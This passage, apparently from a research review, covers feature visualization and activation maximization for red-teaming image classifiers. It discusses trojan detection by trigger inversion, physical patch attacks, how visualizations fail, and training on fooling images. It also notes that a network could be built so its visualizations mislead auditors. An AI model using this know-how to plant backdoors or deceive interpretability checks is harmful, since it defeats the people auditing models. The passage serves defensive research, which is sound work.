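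Normally trained networks do contain weaknesses that resemble planted trojans. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives examples of small synthesized patches that act as triggers in networks whose training data nobody had tampered with. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful way to detect trojans in TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to find an input pattern that causes a wrong output, so it closely resembles activation maximization on a class score.

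The programme's evaluators compared the two kinds of weakness in traffic-sign classifiers, some clean and some with planted triggers. They optimized patches to make each model misread signs in a consistent way. The patches went through an image pipeline that closely matched the one used for the training data, including effects such as rain and fog, so the results are less likely to depend on unnatural processing. The evaluators varied the size and position of the patches. The small patches on the sign itself, covering 5% to 15% of its area, matched the form of the planted triggers.

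Some of the small patches on trojaned models fooled the model more than 80% of the time. Where the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches caused the same wrong answer as the trigger, and most of them looked like it. In these cases, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. When the evaluators excluded them, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. A suitable patch could exploit the models' natural weaknesses, but these were less reliable than the planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time.

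The patch's content also mattered. The evaluators replaced the optimized patches with black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs. In almost every case, small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs fooled the models less than 10% of the time. Black squares on the sign sometimes fooled them more often, but the optimized patches always fooled them most often, so covering part of the sign does not fully explain the errors.

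Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack from natural weaknesses. This supports the caveat about the 2023 benchmark, at least for patches, because a fault that works almost every time is a much clearer target for a search than one that works occasionally. A tool's score on planted trojans therefore probably overestimates how many natural faults it would find. The natural-feature trojans, which succeeded 18% to 43% of the time, are probably the better guide, although those associations were also trained in deliberately.

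## How much of what they show is an artifact of unnatural input?

When a developer runs activation maximization on a model without planted trojans, some of the results will be artifacts. The number depends on how far the search strays from natural images and on who supplies the model's inputs.

### Why maximization leaves the data manifold

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Natural images occupy a tiny part of it, which researchers call the data manifold and picture as a thin curved surface. A small change of lighting or viewpoint moves an image along this surface, while most arbitrary pixel changes move it off. Training corrects a network's outputs only on the examples it receives, so its outputs far from the manifold are whatever the weights happen to produce.

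The network also cannot reject an invalid input. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a square-root function can reject a negative number. An animal classifier given a picture of a car still returns the name of an animal.

Maximizing f(x) alone does not keep a search near the manifold of natural inputs, and nearly all of the input space lies outside it. *Probing the Probes* reports that an unconstrained search for images matching a concept vector often produces high-frequency patterns similar to those in adversarial examples. A prior helps, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that even with a perfect prior, the single most probable point in a high-dimensional space can be unlike nearly all the points that actually occur.

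The linear unit from the first section illustrates this. Suppose that the 10,000 pixels of natural images vary independently around grey, normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5 and no limits on their values. The most probable image is then uniform grey. But the pixels of a typical image differ from grey by about 0.5 on average, and with so many pixels this average hardly varies between images, so a uniform grey image effectively never occurs.

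Suppose a search maximizes the image's log-probability plus six times the unit's activation. The best image shifts each pixel from grey by 0.015 in the direction of its weight. Its activation is 1.5, or three standard deviations above the mean, and it looks almost blank. An image drawn at random from the distribution that the same objective defines has the same activation on average, but it looks ordinary because the shift of 0.015 is added to normal pixel variation. Since the prior and the objective are the same in both cases, the first image is unnatural only because it was found by maximizing.

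*A Distributional View* therefore recommends sampling from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly the activation counts. A diffusion model stands in for p. The experiments used 100 latents from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a layer of the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The sampled images averaged 2.92 and those from magnitude-constrained optimization 1.92, at similar activations (16.2 and 16.5). So high activation does not require images as strange as maximization tends to produce.

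### Different routes to the same class score

Even a recognizable visualization may affect the network differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a sanity check for this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), using Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and the standard visualization method of Olah and colleagues. They visualized the output units because each is known to stand for one class, unlike hidden units, which have no known target. If the network processes a visualization of "cat" the way it processes a photograph of a cat, both should activate many of the same units in the intermediate layers, such as those that respond to paws.

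For each layer, the team ranked the units by activation and measured how well the rankings for two images agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation. Any two images produce some agreement, so the team rescaled the results. Written as a formula, the scale is

normalized similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here s is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, d is the average between photographs of different classes, and v is the average between a visualization and photographs of its own class. With invented values of 0.50 for s, 0.30 for d and 0.32 for v, the score is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that cat visualizations resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 would mean that they resemble cat photographs no more than pizza photographs do.

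The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

The low scores extend beyond the earliest layers, where differences might be harmless because a good drawing of a cat need not share a photograph's edges and colours. They also appear in layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should produce activations similar to a photograph's. The rise near the end is weak reassurance, because the search optimizes the final layer's output, so we would expect some agreement just before it even if activations in earlier layers differed.

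Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their main experiment covers one network and one visualization method, so the two-thirds figure may not carry over to others. A low score also does not prove that a particular error is an artifact. For example, a traffic light pasted over a bee may also produce an unusual pattern of activations, but an attacker could still use it. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a high score proves little as well.

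The team also trained a simple classifier to tell natural images from visualizations, including the intermediate images produced as a visualization is optimized from noise. It classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. This matters for training because a model that can separate the two kinds of input so easily could learn to treat them differently. The difference also lets someone who controls a network build it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on natural images barely changes.

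### Later methods and the sanity check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied a version of the check to a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. The search raises the target activation but pays a penalty for moving away from the photograph:

maximize f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Here x₀ is the photograph and h gives the activations of a chosen hidden layer. The program applies the same random crops and noise to both images before comparing them. Measuring the distance in an early layer worked better than measuring it in pixels, because the pixel distance left only faint patterns spread across the image.

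On average, the resulting images followed the internal paths of natural images of the class more closely than those natural images followed one another's. This was not true of conventional visualizations. With λ at zero, the images drifted away from natural paths, so starting the search from a photograph was evidently not enough to keep them close to those paths.

The score is good partly because the penalty directly rewards hidden activations like those of a photograph. The images can also still be misleading. When the method accentuated "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, it drew bus-like features that the network had not associated with the iguana. To avoid this, the method adds a mask that shows changes only where the original image already contributed to the activation.

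More recent work has mostly used other measures. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replace activation maximization with a comparison to real images. They record how strongly each channel responds across a set of real images, then search for an image whose channels respond with a similar spread of values. This removes the advantage of repeated patterns and artificial colours, which produce more high activations than real images do.

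A ResNet-50 assigned 99.90% of the VITAL images generated from it to the intended class, but only 21.30% of the Fourier visualizations and 29.43% of those from magnitude-constrained optimization, even though both of those methods had optimized for that class's score. CLIP, which played no part in the search, identified 66.62% of the VITAL images, 6.73% of the Fourier images and 69.11% of real ones. A developer who took a Fourier image as an example of what the network classifies as a volcano would often be wrong, because the network often assigns such images to a different class.

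VITAL's high scores are unsurprising, because these scores measure whether an image is recognizable and VITAL copies feature statistics from photographs of the class. *A Distributional View* also relies on image-quality measures and ratings. None of these measures shows that the network reaches its answer on a synthesized image for the same reasons as on a photograph. The sanity check would also be somewhat circular for VITAL, because it optimizes hidden activations to match those of real images.

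### What the location of a peak reveals

Geirhos and colleagues proved that the location of a function's peak guarantees little about its other values, which is a more basic limit that better images would not remove.

Suppose that someone knows exactly where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and what it is at both points. They use some rule, as clever as they like, to predict the activation on every other input. The theorem states that for any such rule there is a neural network unit with the same two extremes on which the rule fails badly. At some input x,

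|true activation − prediction| ≥ (maximum − minimum) / 2

The visualization cannot guarantee a more accurate prediction of a new input's activation than always guessing the midpoint between the minimum and maximum, which is never off by more than half the range. A companion result shows that the visualization cannot even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

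In a small example from the proof, x runs from 0 to 1 and measures, say, how boldly an image is striped. Two units both have an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Unit A's activation stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1, while unit B's climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Perfect visualization would show the same bold stripes for both units, but on a half-striped image A's activation is 0 and B's is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Tilting the flat parts very slightly would make each peak unique without changing the conclusion.

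Stronger assumptions about the function are of limited help. The result still holds for functions made of flat pieces and for functions that only increase. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions, the error is still guaranteed to be at least a quarter of the range, down from a half. The extremes determine the function only in very simple cases, such as a straight line with a single input.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained network's values aren't chosen to mislead the viewer, so visualizations could still be informative about most units on most images. The example does apply well to red-teaming, though. If a network classifies a synthesized image of extreme stripes as a zebra, someone still has to test it on a faintly striped horse to find out how it classifies that.

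### How well people predict activations from visualizations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how informative visualizations are in practice. Participants saw reference images for one channel of Inception-V1, then guessed which of two new photographs activated that channel strongly. The references were either images synthesized by the method of Olah and colleagues or natural images from ImageNet with very high or low activations.

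Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with natural ones (chance was 50%). Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references. This first experiment had ten participants, and a second with 23 replicated the finding. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% with synthesized references and 73% with natural ones. Neither experience with neural networks nor choosing channels for their interpretable visualizations made a significant difference.

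The synthesized images clearly carried information about natural ones, so they were not merely artifacts. But a developer could have done better by looking through the dataset, at least for this purpose. The task was also made easier by using two photographs from opposite extremes.

Defenders of synthesized images argue that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs of dogs nearly always contain both eyes and faces, so they may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different square in each. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated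 the unit more.

The 323 online participants were right about 67% of the time with synthesized references and 66% to 67% of the time with the alternatives. These included natural images, a mixture of synthesized and natural images, and natural images blurred except for the most important patch. Without references, participants were right 60% of the time, probably because the contents of the photographs offered some clues. The synthesized references therefore improved accuracy by about seven percentage points and had no clear advantage over natural images.

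Both studies used an older network and a visualization method from 2017. In a study with 58 people, Görgün and colleagues found that VITAL's images were easier to name than those of earlier methods, but naming an image is a different task from predicting what the network will do. The earlier results are still relevant to training because they show a gap between what a synthesized image depicts and which natural images activate the same unit.

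### Changes in behaviour that the pictures miss

Artifacts are false alarms, but visualizations can also look normal when a model has a fault. That error matters just as much to anyone who relies on these images for red-teaming. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained or collected 24 unusual versions of ResNet-50 and compared them with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

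One of their five methods, called a caricature, was a form of activation maximization, and the other four were attribution methods. Making a caricature involves searching for an image whose activations in a given layer point as strongly as possible in the same direction as a photograph's. The resulting image exaggerates what the layer detects in the photograph.

Denain and Steinhardt scored each model by how much its pictures differed from those of the normal models, divided by the typical difference among the normal models' pictures. They measured these differences with a distance that approximates human perception. A method detected an unusual model if the model's score, averaged over 50 test images, was higher than that of every normal model.

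| How the model was unusual | Number of models | Detected by caricatures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarially trained | 6 | 6 |
| Trained to rely on shape more than texture | 1 | 1 |
| Contained a backdoor | 6 | 6 |
| Trained with class numbers printed on some images | 4 | 1 |
| Trained on images with blurred faces | 1 | 0 |
| Trained without any images of one class | 3 | 0 |

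The first three kinds usually lower a model's ordinary test accuracy, so a developer would notice them without any pictures. Detecting all six backdoors is more impressive, although it requires normal models for comparison. The failures on missing classes are discouraging because these models never recognized the missing class.

The choice of images may explain some of those misses, because fifty random ImageNet photographs will rarely include one particular class out of 1,000. Denain and Steinhardt therefore also tested whether the scores could pick out the inputs on which a model behaved abnormally. In the last layer they examined, caricatures did this fairly well for most backdoors, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.69 to 0.93. For the missing classes, the values were 0.46 to 0.51, no better than chance, even though the model was certain to misclassify photographs from those classes.

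### How often automatic tests are invalid

Software engineers also face the problem of unnatural input when they test neural networks. Some of their tools automatically generate test images by changing a starting image to make the network err or to activate more of its neurons. These tools are closely related to activation maximization, and their users want to know how many of the tests are worth a developer's time.

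Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three such tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. To judge whether the generated tests were valid, they trained a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. It rejected 42% of the tests on average. It rejected every test from DeepConcolic, but no more than 46% of those from DLFuzz on any classifier.

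The invalid tests also inflated neuron coverage, a measure of thoroughness defined as the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates beyond a threshold. In one case, valid tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding invalid ones raised the figure to 80.8%. A search scored on activating neurons can therefore raise its score by leaving the manifold, as activation maximization can.

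Dola's group then added the autoencoder's estimate of an image's probability to DeepXplore's objective. All the tests their method kept were valid, and it produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as before for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. However, the group used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check the results, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how people would judge them.

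Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to assess the validity of images from five generators. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently assign it a label from the task's list, so a valid image need not be realistic. They had two people assess each image and discarded the images on which the two disagreed. Automatic validators accepted 84% of the images overall and agreed with the human verdict 78% of the time.

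The validators were stricter than people on some images and more lenient on others. For handwritten digits, they accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's images, but people found 81% valid, because a digit on a speckled background is still readable. The 42% in the earlier study is therefore better understood as the share of tests that look unlike the training data than as the share that are meaningless. For ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including some that people rejected as incoherent patches. The human rejections came from a small sample, since one generator accounted for most of them and its two assessors agreed on only ten images.

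Riccio and Tonella also found that many valid images no longer matched their original label. For house numbers, people confirmed the expected label on an average of only 38% of the valid images across the five tools. Sinvad, a generator that changes the internal code of a generative model, produced house numbers that were valid 90% of the time but kept their label only 9% of the time. The search had turned a 5 into, say, a convincing 1, which the network correctly classified as a 1. Such an image is neither an artifact nor a failure of the network, and training on it with the original label would teach the model the wrong answer.

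Tools that alter pixels directly changed labels less often. On handwritten digits, two such tools preserved 92% and 99% of labels, compared with 54% and 58% for two tools based on generative models. The study covered only one starting class per task, the digit 5 or pizza, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that a natural appearance and a correct label are separate requirements.

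### When the attacker chooses the input

One objection to this concern about naturalness is that attackers have no reason to restrict themselves to natural inputs. Riccio and Tonella accept this for tools that alter pixels, which they consider more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, which checks whether a system works in ordinary use. Outside an attack, such corruptions would be rare unless the camera malfunctioned.

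Whether a response is an artifact depends on how the system receives images as well as on the image itself. If anyone can upload files to a classifier, an attacker can give it any arrangement of pixels, including a fooling image. If the only input is a camera mounted on a road, the attacker must produce something that still works after printing, at various distances and in changing light. The response to a static-like image that works only with exact pixel values may be a real failure in the first system and an artifact in the second.

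An unnatural input can be unimportant even if an attacker could submit it. An attacker gains little by making a classifier label static as a bell pepper unless some decision depends on that label, but could gain more if the classifier controls access or filters forbidden material. The objection is persuasive when an attacker has a motive and a way to submit the input, but it doesn't make every unnatural response worth fixing.

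Strong priors reduce artifacts by excluding inputs, but some of those inputs may cause real failures, which is a reason not to rely on strong priors alone. *A Distributional View* acknowledges that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures while "missing non-natural but model-relevant evidence". *DEXTER* is more restricted because it searches for a text prompt and gives it to an unchanged diffusion model, so it can't find a weakness that depends on a texture no prompt can describe. VITAL has a similar limitation because it picks its reference photographs for a class at random from that class. If a rare object wrongly triggers the class but appears in none of those photographs, nothing in the method would lead it to draw that object.

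Developers who test for both accidents and attacks would therefore benefit from running searches with both weak and strong priors. The search with the weak prior will return more artifacts, so having a way to sort the results becomes more important.

### Tests that separate artifacts from real failures

Two or more people can do the initial sorting by labeling the synthesized image without knowing the model's answer. If they agree on a label that the model missed, the error is worth pursuing. If their label matches the model's, there is no error, whatever the search was aiming for. An image that nobody can recognize matters only if an attacker could submit it.

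The next check is how strongly the unit responds. Geirhos and colleagues found that feature visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than any natural image does. A developer can record the highest activation over a large set of natural images and rerun the search with that value as a ceiling. If the error disappears, it may depend on activations that natural inputs never reach. Fading the suspicious feature into a photograph in steps gives more detail, because it also measures the activations between the extremes.

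A more direct test is to rebuild the feature from natural material, as in the copy/paste attacks with the traffic light. The test should use many photographs and report the share on which the model's answer changes. It also needs a control, such as unrelated objects of the same size in the same positions, because covering part of a picture can cause errors by itself. A positive result is strong evidence that natural features can trigger the error, but a negative result is weaker evidence against this because the tester may have picked the wrong object.

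Repeating the search with a different prior and different starting points helps to identify features that come from the image generator. Comparison with normally trained models, as in Denain and Steinhardt's study, can show that a pattern is peculiar to the model under test, but not that a shared pattern is harmless. The layer-by-layer similarity check can flag visualizations that the network processes unusually, but it should not be the deciding test of whether they are artifacts.

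Finally, the input has to be tested under the conditions it would meet on its way to the model. An uploaded file may be compressed and resized. For a camera, the image has to be printed and photographed from several angles and distances, with an ordinary printed picture as a control. If the model still gives the wrong answer, and the control does not cause the same error, an attacker can trigger the failure, even if the image is unrecognizable to people.

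## What does a model learn when these inputs are labelled as belonging to no class?

Many activation-maximizing inputs show nothing a person can name, but a developer can still train on them by labelling them as none of the classes. Researchers call these examples negatives. A network easily learns to reject the negatives in its training set. It is much less certain to reject the images that the next search produces, and several groups have tested this by searching again after training.

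### Fifteen networks on handwritten digits

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on MNIST in 2014. They started with LeNet, a small convolutional network that misclassified 0.94% of the validation digits, and evolved pattern-network images that it confidently classified as digits. They then added an eleventh class containing 6,000 images from these runs, about as many as MNIST has of each digit. Half came from the last generation of a run and half from the first, before selection had raised the network's confidence.

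The team trained a second network on the enlarged dataset and evolved new images to fool it. They then added 1,000 of those images to the eleventh class and trained a third network. By the fifteenth network, the training set contained 19,000 fooling images, about a quarter of the total.

Labelling these inputs as belonging to no class did not make the networks hard to fool. Evolutionary search still found many unrecognizable images that the second network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The median confidence over 30 runs was 97.4% for the second network and 99.2% for the fifteenth. It dropped to 72.5% for the fourth and 76.1% for the seventh, but rose back above 97% for the network after each.

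The networks learned to recognize the eleventh class almost perfectly. The fifteenth network misclassified 0.95% of the 10,000 validation digits (95 errors) and 0.79% of a larger set that also included 2,300 images which had fooled earlier networks (97 errors), so it missed only about two of the fooling images. Evolution still found new fooling images in only 200 generations. Training did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary digits, where the error rate stayed between 0.83% and 1.01% throughout.

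### The 1,001st class

The same approach seemed to work on ImageNet. Nguyen's group added a 1,001st class with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class, and trained a second network. When the group evolved new images against this network, its median confidence was 11.7%, compared with 88.1% for the original network. The original network's median confidence on natural photographs it misclassified was 33.7%. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the new class was not over-represented.

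Nguyen and colleagues suspect that pattern-network images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from MNIST digits. This is plausible, since a digit is a few simple strokes on a plain background, and pattern networks produce similar images.

They then showed the retrained network 70 recognizable pattern-network pictures from the website PicBreeder, unlike any it had seen before, and it put 45 (64%) into the fooling class. It had learned features that pattern-network images share, whether or not they depict anything. The makeup of the new class probably encouraged this, because half of its images came from the first generation and had little in common with the rest except the generator. The original network's first answer for a PicBreeder picture had often been related to the name given by the picture's human breeder. If a recognizable drawing should count as what it depicts, most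 of the 45 answers are errors that the retraining introduced.

A network can learn to reject a style without changing how it responds to anything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blue and orange patches in an evolved image give "starfish" a logit of 10, while all other logits are very low. The original network then gives "starfish" a probability of almost 1. If we add a 1,001st class that responds to the style of pattern-network images with a logit of 12, the probability of "starfish" falls to 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, even though the network responds to the patches as before. Further evolution can hardly avoid this penalty, because every candidate image comes from a pattern network.

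The fall from 88.1% to 11.7% is therefore weak evidence that the network had stopped relying on patches of colour. Gradient ascent on pixels produces images in a different style, which the new class might not cover. The group had shown that such images could fool the original network into 99.99% confidence, but tested the retrained network only with pattern-network images, and only for one round.

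### How far fooling images transfer

Old fooling images are a poor test of a retrained network, because many are less effective on any network they weren't evolved against. Nguyen's group measured this with pairs of networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The group evolved images against each network and tested them on the other.

On ImageNet, the two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both were more than 99% confident in that label for only 6.1%. On MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. When the networks agreed on a label, the network used to evolve the image was more confident in 96.6% of cases on ImageNet and 92.2% on MNIST. A drop in confidence on old images may therefore come from new starting weights rather than from the negatives.

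Networks with different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a deeper network, to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. Both rates are far above chance for 1,000 classes, so the networks must share some of the features that the images exploit. These shared features were enough to fool three different networks at once. When the group evolved images to raise the three networks' average confidence, that average reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes within 4,000 generations.

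### Lowering confidence on worst-case noise

In these experiments, the negatives stayed the same while each network trained. Adversarial training instead generates new examples as the model changes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) applied this idea to noise in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

They first proved that ReLU networks, a common type whose units replace negative sums with zero, make high-confidence predictions far from the data because of their structure. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes linearly with α. Unless two slopes are exactly equal, the gap between the highest logit and the others then grows without limit. With slopes of 2 and 1.5,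 for example, the gap between two logits grows by 5 whenever α grows by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The highest probability therefore approaches 1 for almost every starting input.

Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images. It does show that rescaling the outputs after training cannot solve the general problem, because dividing all logits by a constant only delays the growth. Hein's group therefore changed the training objective:

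min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) ] + λ E_z [ max over u near z of log c(θ, u) ]

Here z is a noise image and c(θ, u) is the highest class probability that the network assigns to u. "Near" means that no pixel differs from z by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inner maximization is activation maximization that starts from noise and stays within a limited region, with the network's confidence as the target. The outer minimization reduces that confidence, which is lowest when every class has equal probability. Half of each training batch was noise, made up of random pixels and of training images with their pixels shuffled, all slightly blurred.

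For comparison, the group also trained networks on the same kind of noise without the inner search. The table gives the average confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Random noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by a 200-step search | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
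| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on random noise taught the network to recognize random noise, but a search starting from that noise still almost always found inputs that the network classified confidently. Training on worst-case noise removed nearly all of these inputs, even though the test used 200 search steps and training used only 40. The network trained this way had a test error of 8.44%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 8.87%. On MNIST, training on random noise was enough.

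The last three rows show how well the training generalized. Confidence fell on house numbers and adversarial examples, neither of which the network had seen in training. It did not fall on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of other kinds of object. Training on noise evidently teaches a network little about how to treat unfamiliar photographs.

Training this way takes 40 extra forward and backward passes through the network for every noise image in the batch. Hein and colleagues describe this as similar to the computation needed for ordinary adversarial training.

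### Classifiers trained against their own samples

Energy-based training goes further by generating negatives from the model itself, anywhere in the input space. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) calls its version a joint energy-based model, or JEM. JEM uses the logits of an ordinary classifier both to classify an image and to estimate how probable the image itself is.

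Write f_y(x) for the logit of class y, and define

S(x) = log Σ_y exp f_y(x)

This is a smooth version of the highest logit. JEM treats exp S(x) as proportional to the probability of the image:

p(x) = exp S(x) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp S(x′) dx′

Z adds up exp S over all possible images, which makes the total probability 1. Nobody can compute it for real images, but training needs only its gradient. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = S(x) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to the weights θ is

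∂ log Z/∂θ = (1/Z) ∫ exp S(x′) · ∂S(x′)/∂θ dx′ = E_{x′∼p} [ ∂S(x′)/∂θ ]

because exp S(x′)/Z is just p(x′). The gradient for a real image x therefore has two terms:

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = ∂S(x)/∂θ − E_{x′∼p} [ ∂S(x′)/∂θ ]

Following this gradient raises S on real images and lowers it on images to which the model assigns high probability. JEM adds this gradient to the usual training on labels.

To estimate the second term, the program has to find images with a high S. It starts from random noise or from an image left over from an earlier search, and then repeats

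x ← x + α ∂S(x)/∂x + a little random noise

for 20 steps. This is gradient ascent on the image with the weights frozen. The gradient works out as

∂S(x)/∂x = Σ_y p(y|x) ∂f_y(x)/∂x

which is an average of the gradients for all the class logits, weighted by the class probabilities. Once one class dominates, the search is maximizing that class's logit, which is activation maximization in its usual form. The weight update then mostly lowers the same logit on the resulting image. So the negative term amounts to training on activation-maximizing inputs, with an instruction to respond to them less. Grathwohl and colleagues point out the same resemblance to adversarial training.

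In theory, the random noise added at each step makes the search sample from probable images instead of climbing to a maximum. JEM's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 140 times smaller than the theory requires for its step size, because correctly scaled noise would overwhelm the gradient. In practice, the procedure is therefore close to plain gradient ascent.

Unlike an extra class, this method doesn't automatically penalize realistic synthesized images. If the search produces a convincing image of a volcano, the negative term lowers S for it, but the first term raises S again when the model trains on photographs of volcanoes. When the model's samples match the real data, the two terms cancel on average and stop changing the weights.

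JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same network after ordinary training and 95.8% after ordinary training with batch normalization, a standard layer that JEM left out. JEM was much more resistant to adversarial examples than an ordinary classifier, although adversarial training did better for many sizes of perturbation. Grathwohl and colleagues also repeated a classic fooling experiment, searching from noise for images that each model classified as a car with more than 90% confidence. The images found for the ordinary network were unstructured noise, while those for JEM had visible features of cars. They concluded that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images.

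Their own results give some reason for doubt. Adding the same number to every logit changes S but leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so a model can learn that static is improbable as an image and still classify it confidently. When the group used p(x) to separate uniform noise from CIFAR-10 photographs, the area under the ROC curve was 1.0. When they used the top class probability instead, the area was 0.41, worse than chance, compared with 0.97 for an ordinary classifier. To benefit from these negatives, a developer may have to check p(x) as well as the classifier's confidence.

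Training was also slow and fragile. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so 20 steps multiply the work many times over. Without reusing old images, the group needed at least 80 steps. Its models regularly diverged, meaning their weights reached useless values, and it had to restart them with a lower learning rate, more search steps or a different random seed. One cause was an occasional stored image with an extremely low S, which produced far larger gradients than the others. Oddly, recently started stored images almost always looked like frogs, and old ones like cars.

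Later work has reduced the computation and instability, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), but it either keeps the search loop or replaces it with a generator that trains against the classifier. Almost all of this work concerns images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines JEM with adversarial training and treats adversarial examples as inputs to which the model should assign low probability. Researchers are still studying the search itself. For example, *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) tests a different sampler on CIFAR-10. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varies the balance between JEM's two objectives and compares the resulting models with human perception.

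### RATIO

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, replaced noise with unfamiliar photographs. Their method, RATIO, applies adversarial training twice:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ E_z [ max over δ′ of L(θ, z + δ′, u) ]

The first part is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, z is a photograph from outside the classes, and the label u gives every class the same probability. For CIFAR-10, the photographs came from a collection of 80 million small images. Each search could change a photograph by a distance of up to 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. These negatives resemble adversarial examples more than images synthesized from scratch, but the aim is the same as with worst-case noise.

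The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The attack in the second column could move a test image by a distance of up to 0.5. The last two columns show how well the top class probability separates CIFAR-10 images from other images, before and after a search raises the confidence on the other images as far as it can. A score of 0.5 in these columns is chance.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Separation | Separation after search |
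|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0% | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar photographs, no search | 96.4% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Unfamiliar photographs, with search | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial training only | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| JEM | 92.8% | 40.5% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Training on unfamiliar photographs without a search gave the best separation between familiar and unfamiliar images when the images were unaltered, but almost no protection when someone searched near the unfamiliar ones for inputs that would fool the model. Adding the search to training raised the score under that attack from 0.09 to 0.82. It also made the model fairly resistant to attacks on familiar images, even though it had only seen those unaltered. RATIO kept both benefits, but its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

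Augustin's group could not confirm the claim that JEM avoids confident answers on nonsense. JEM's average confidence on unfamiliar images was 69.7%, compared with 62.0% for the ordinary network. Comparing JEM with RATIO is somewhat unfair, since only RATIO trained on a huge collection of unfamiliar photographs. But JEM's result still counts against the original claim, which did not depend on such a collection.

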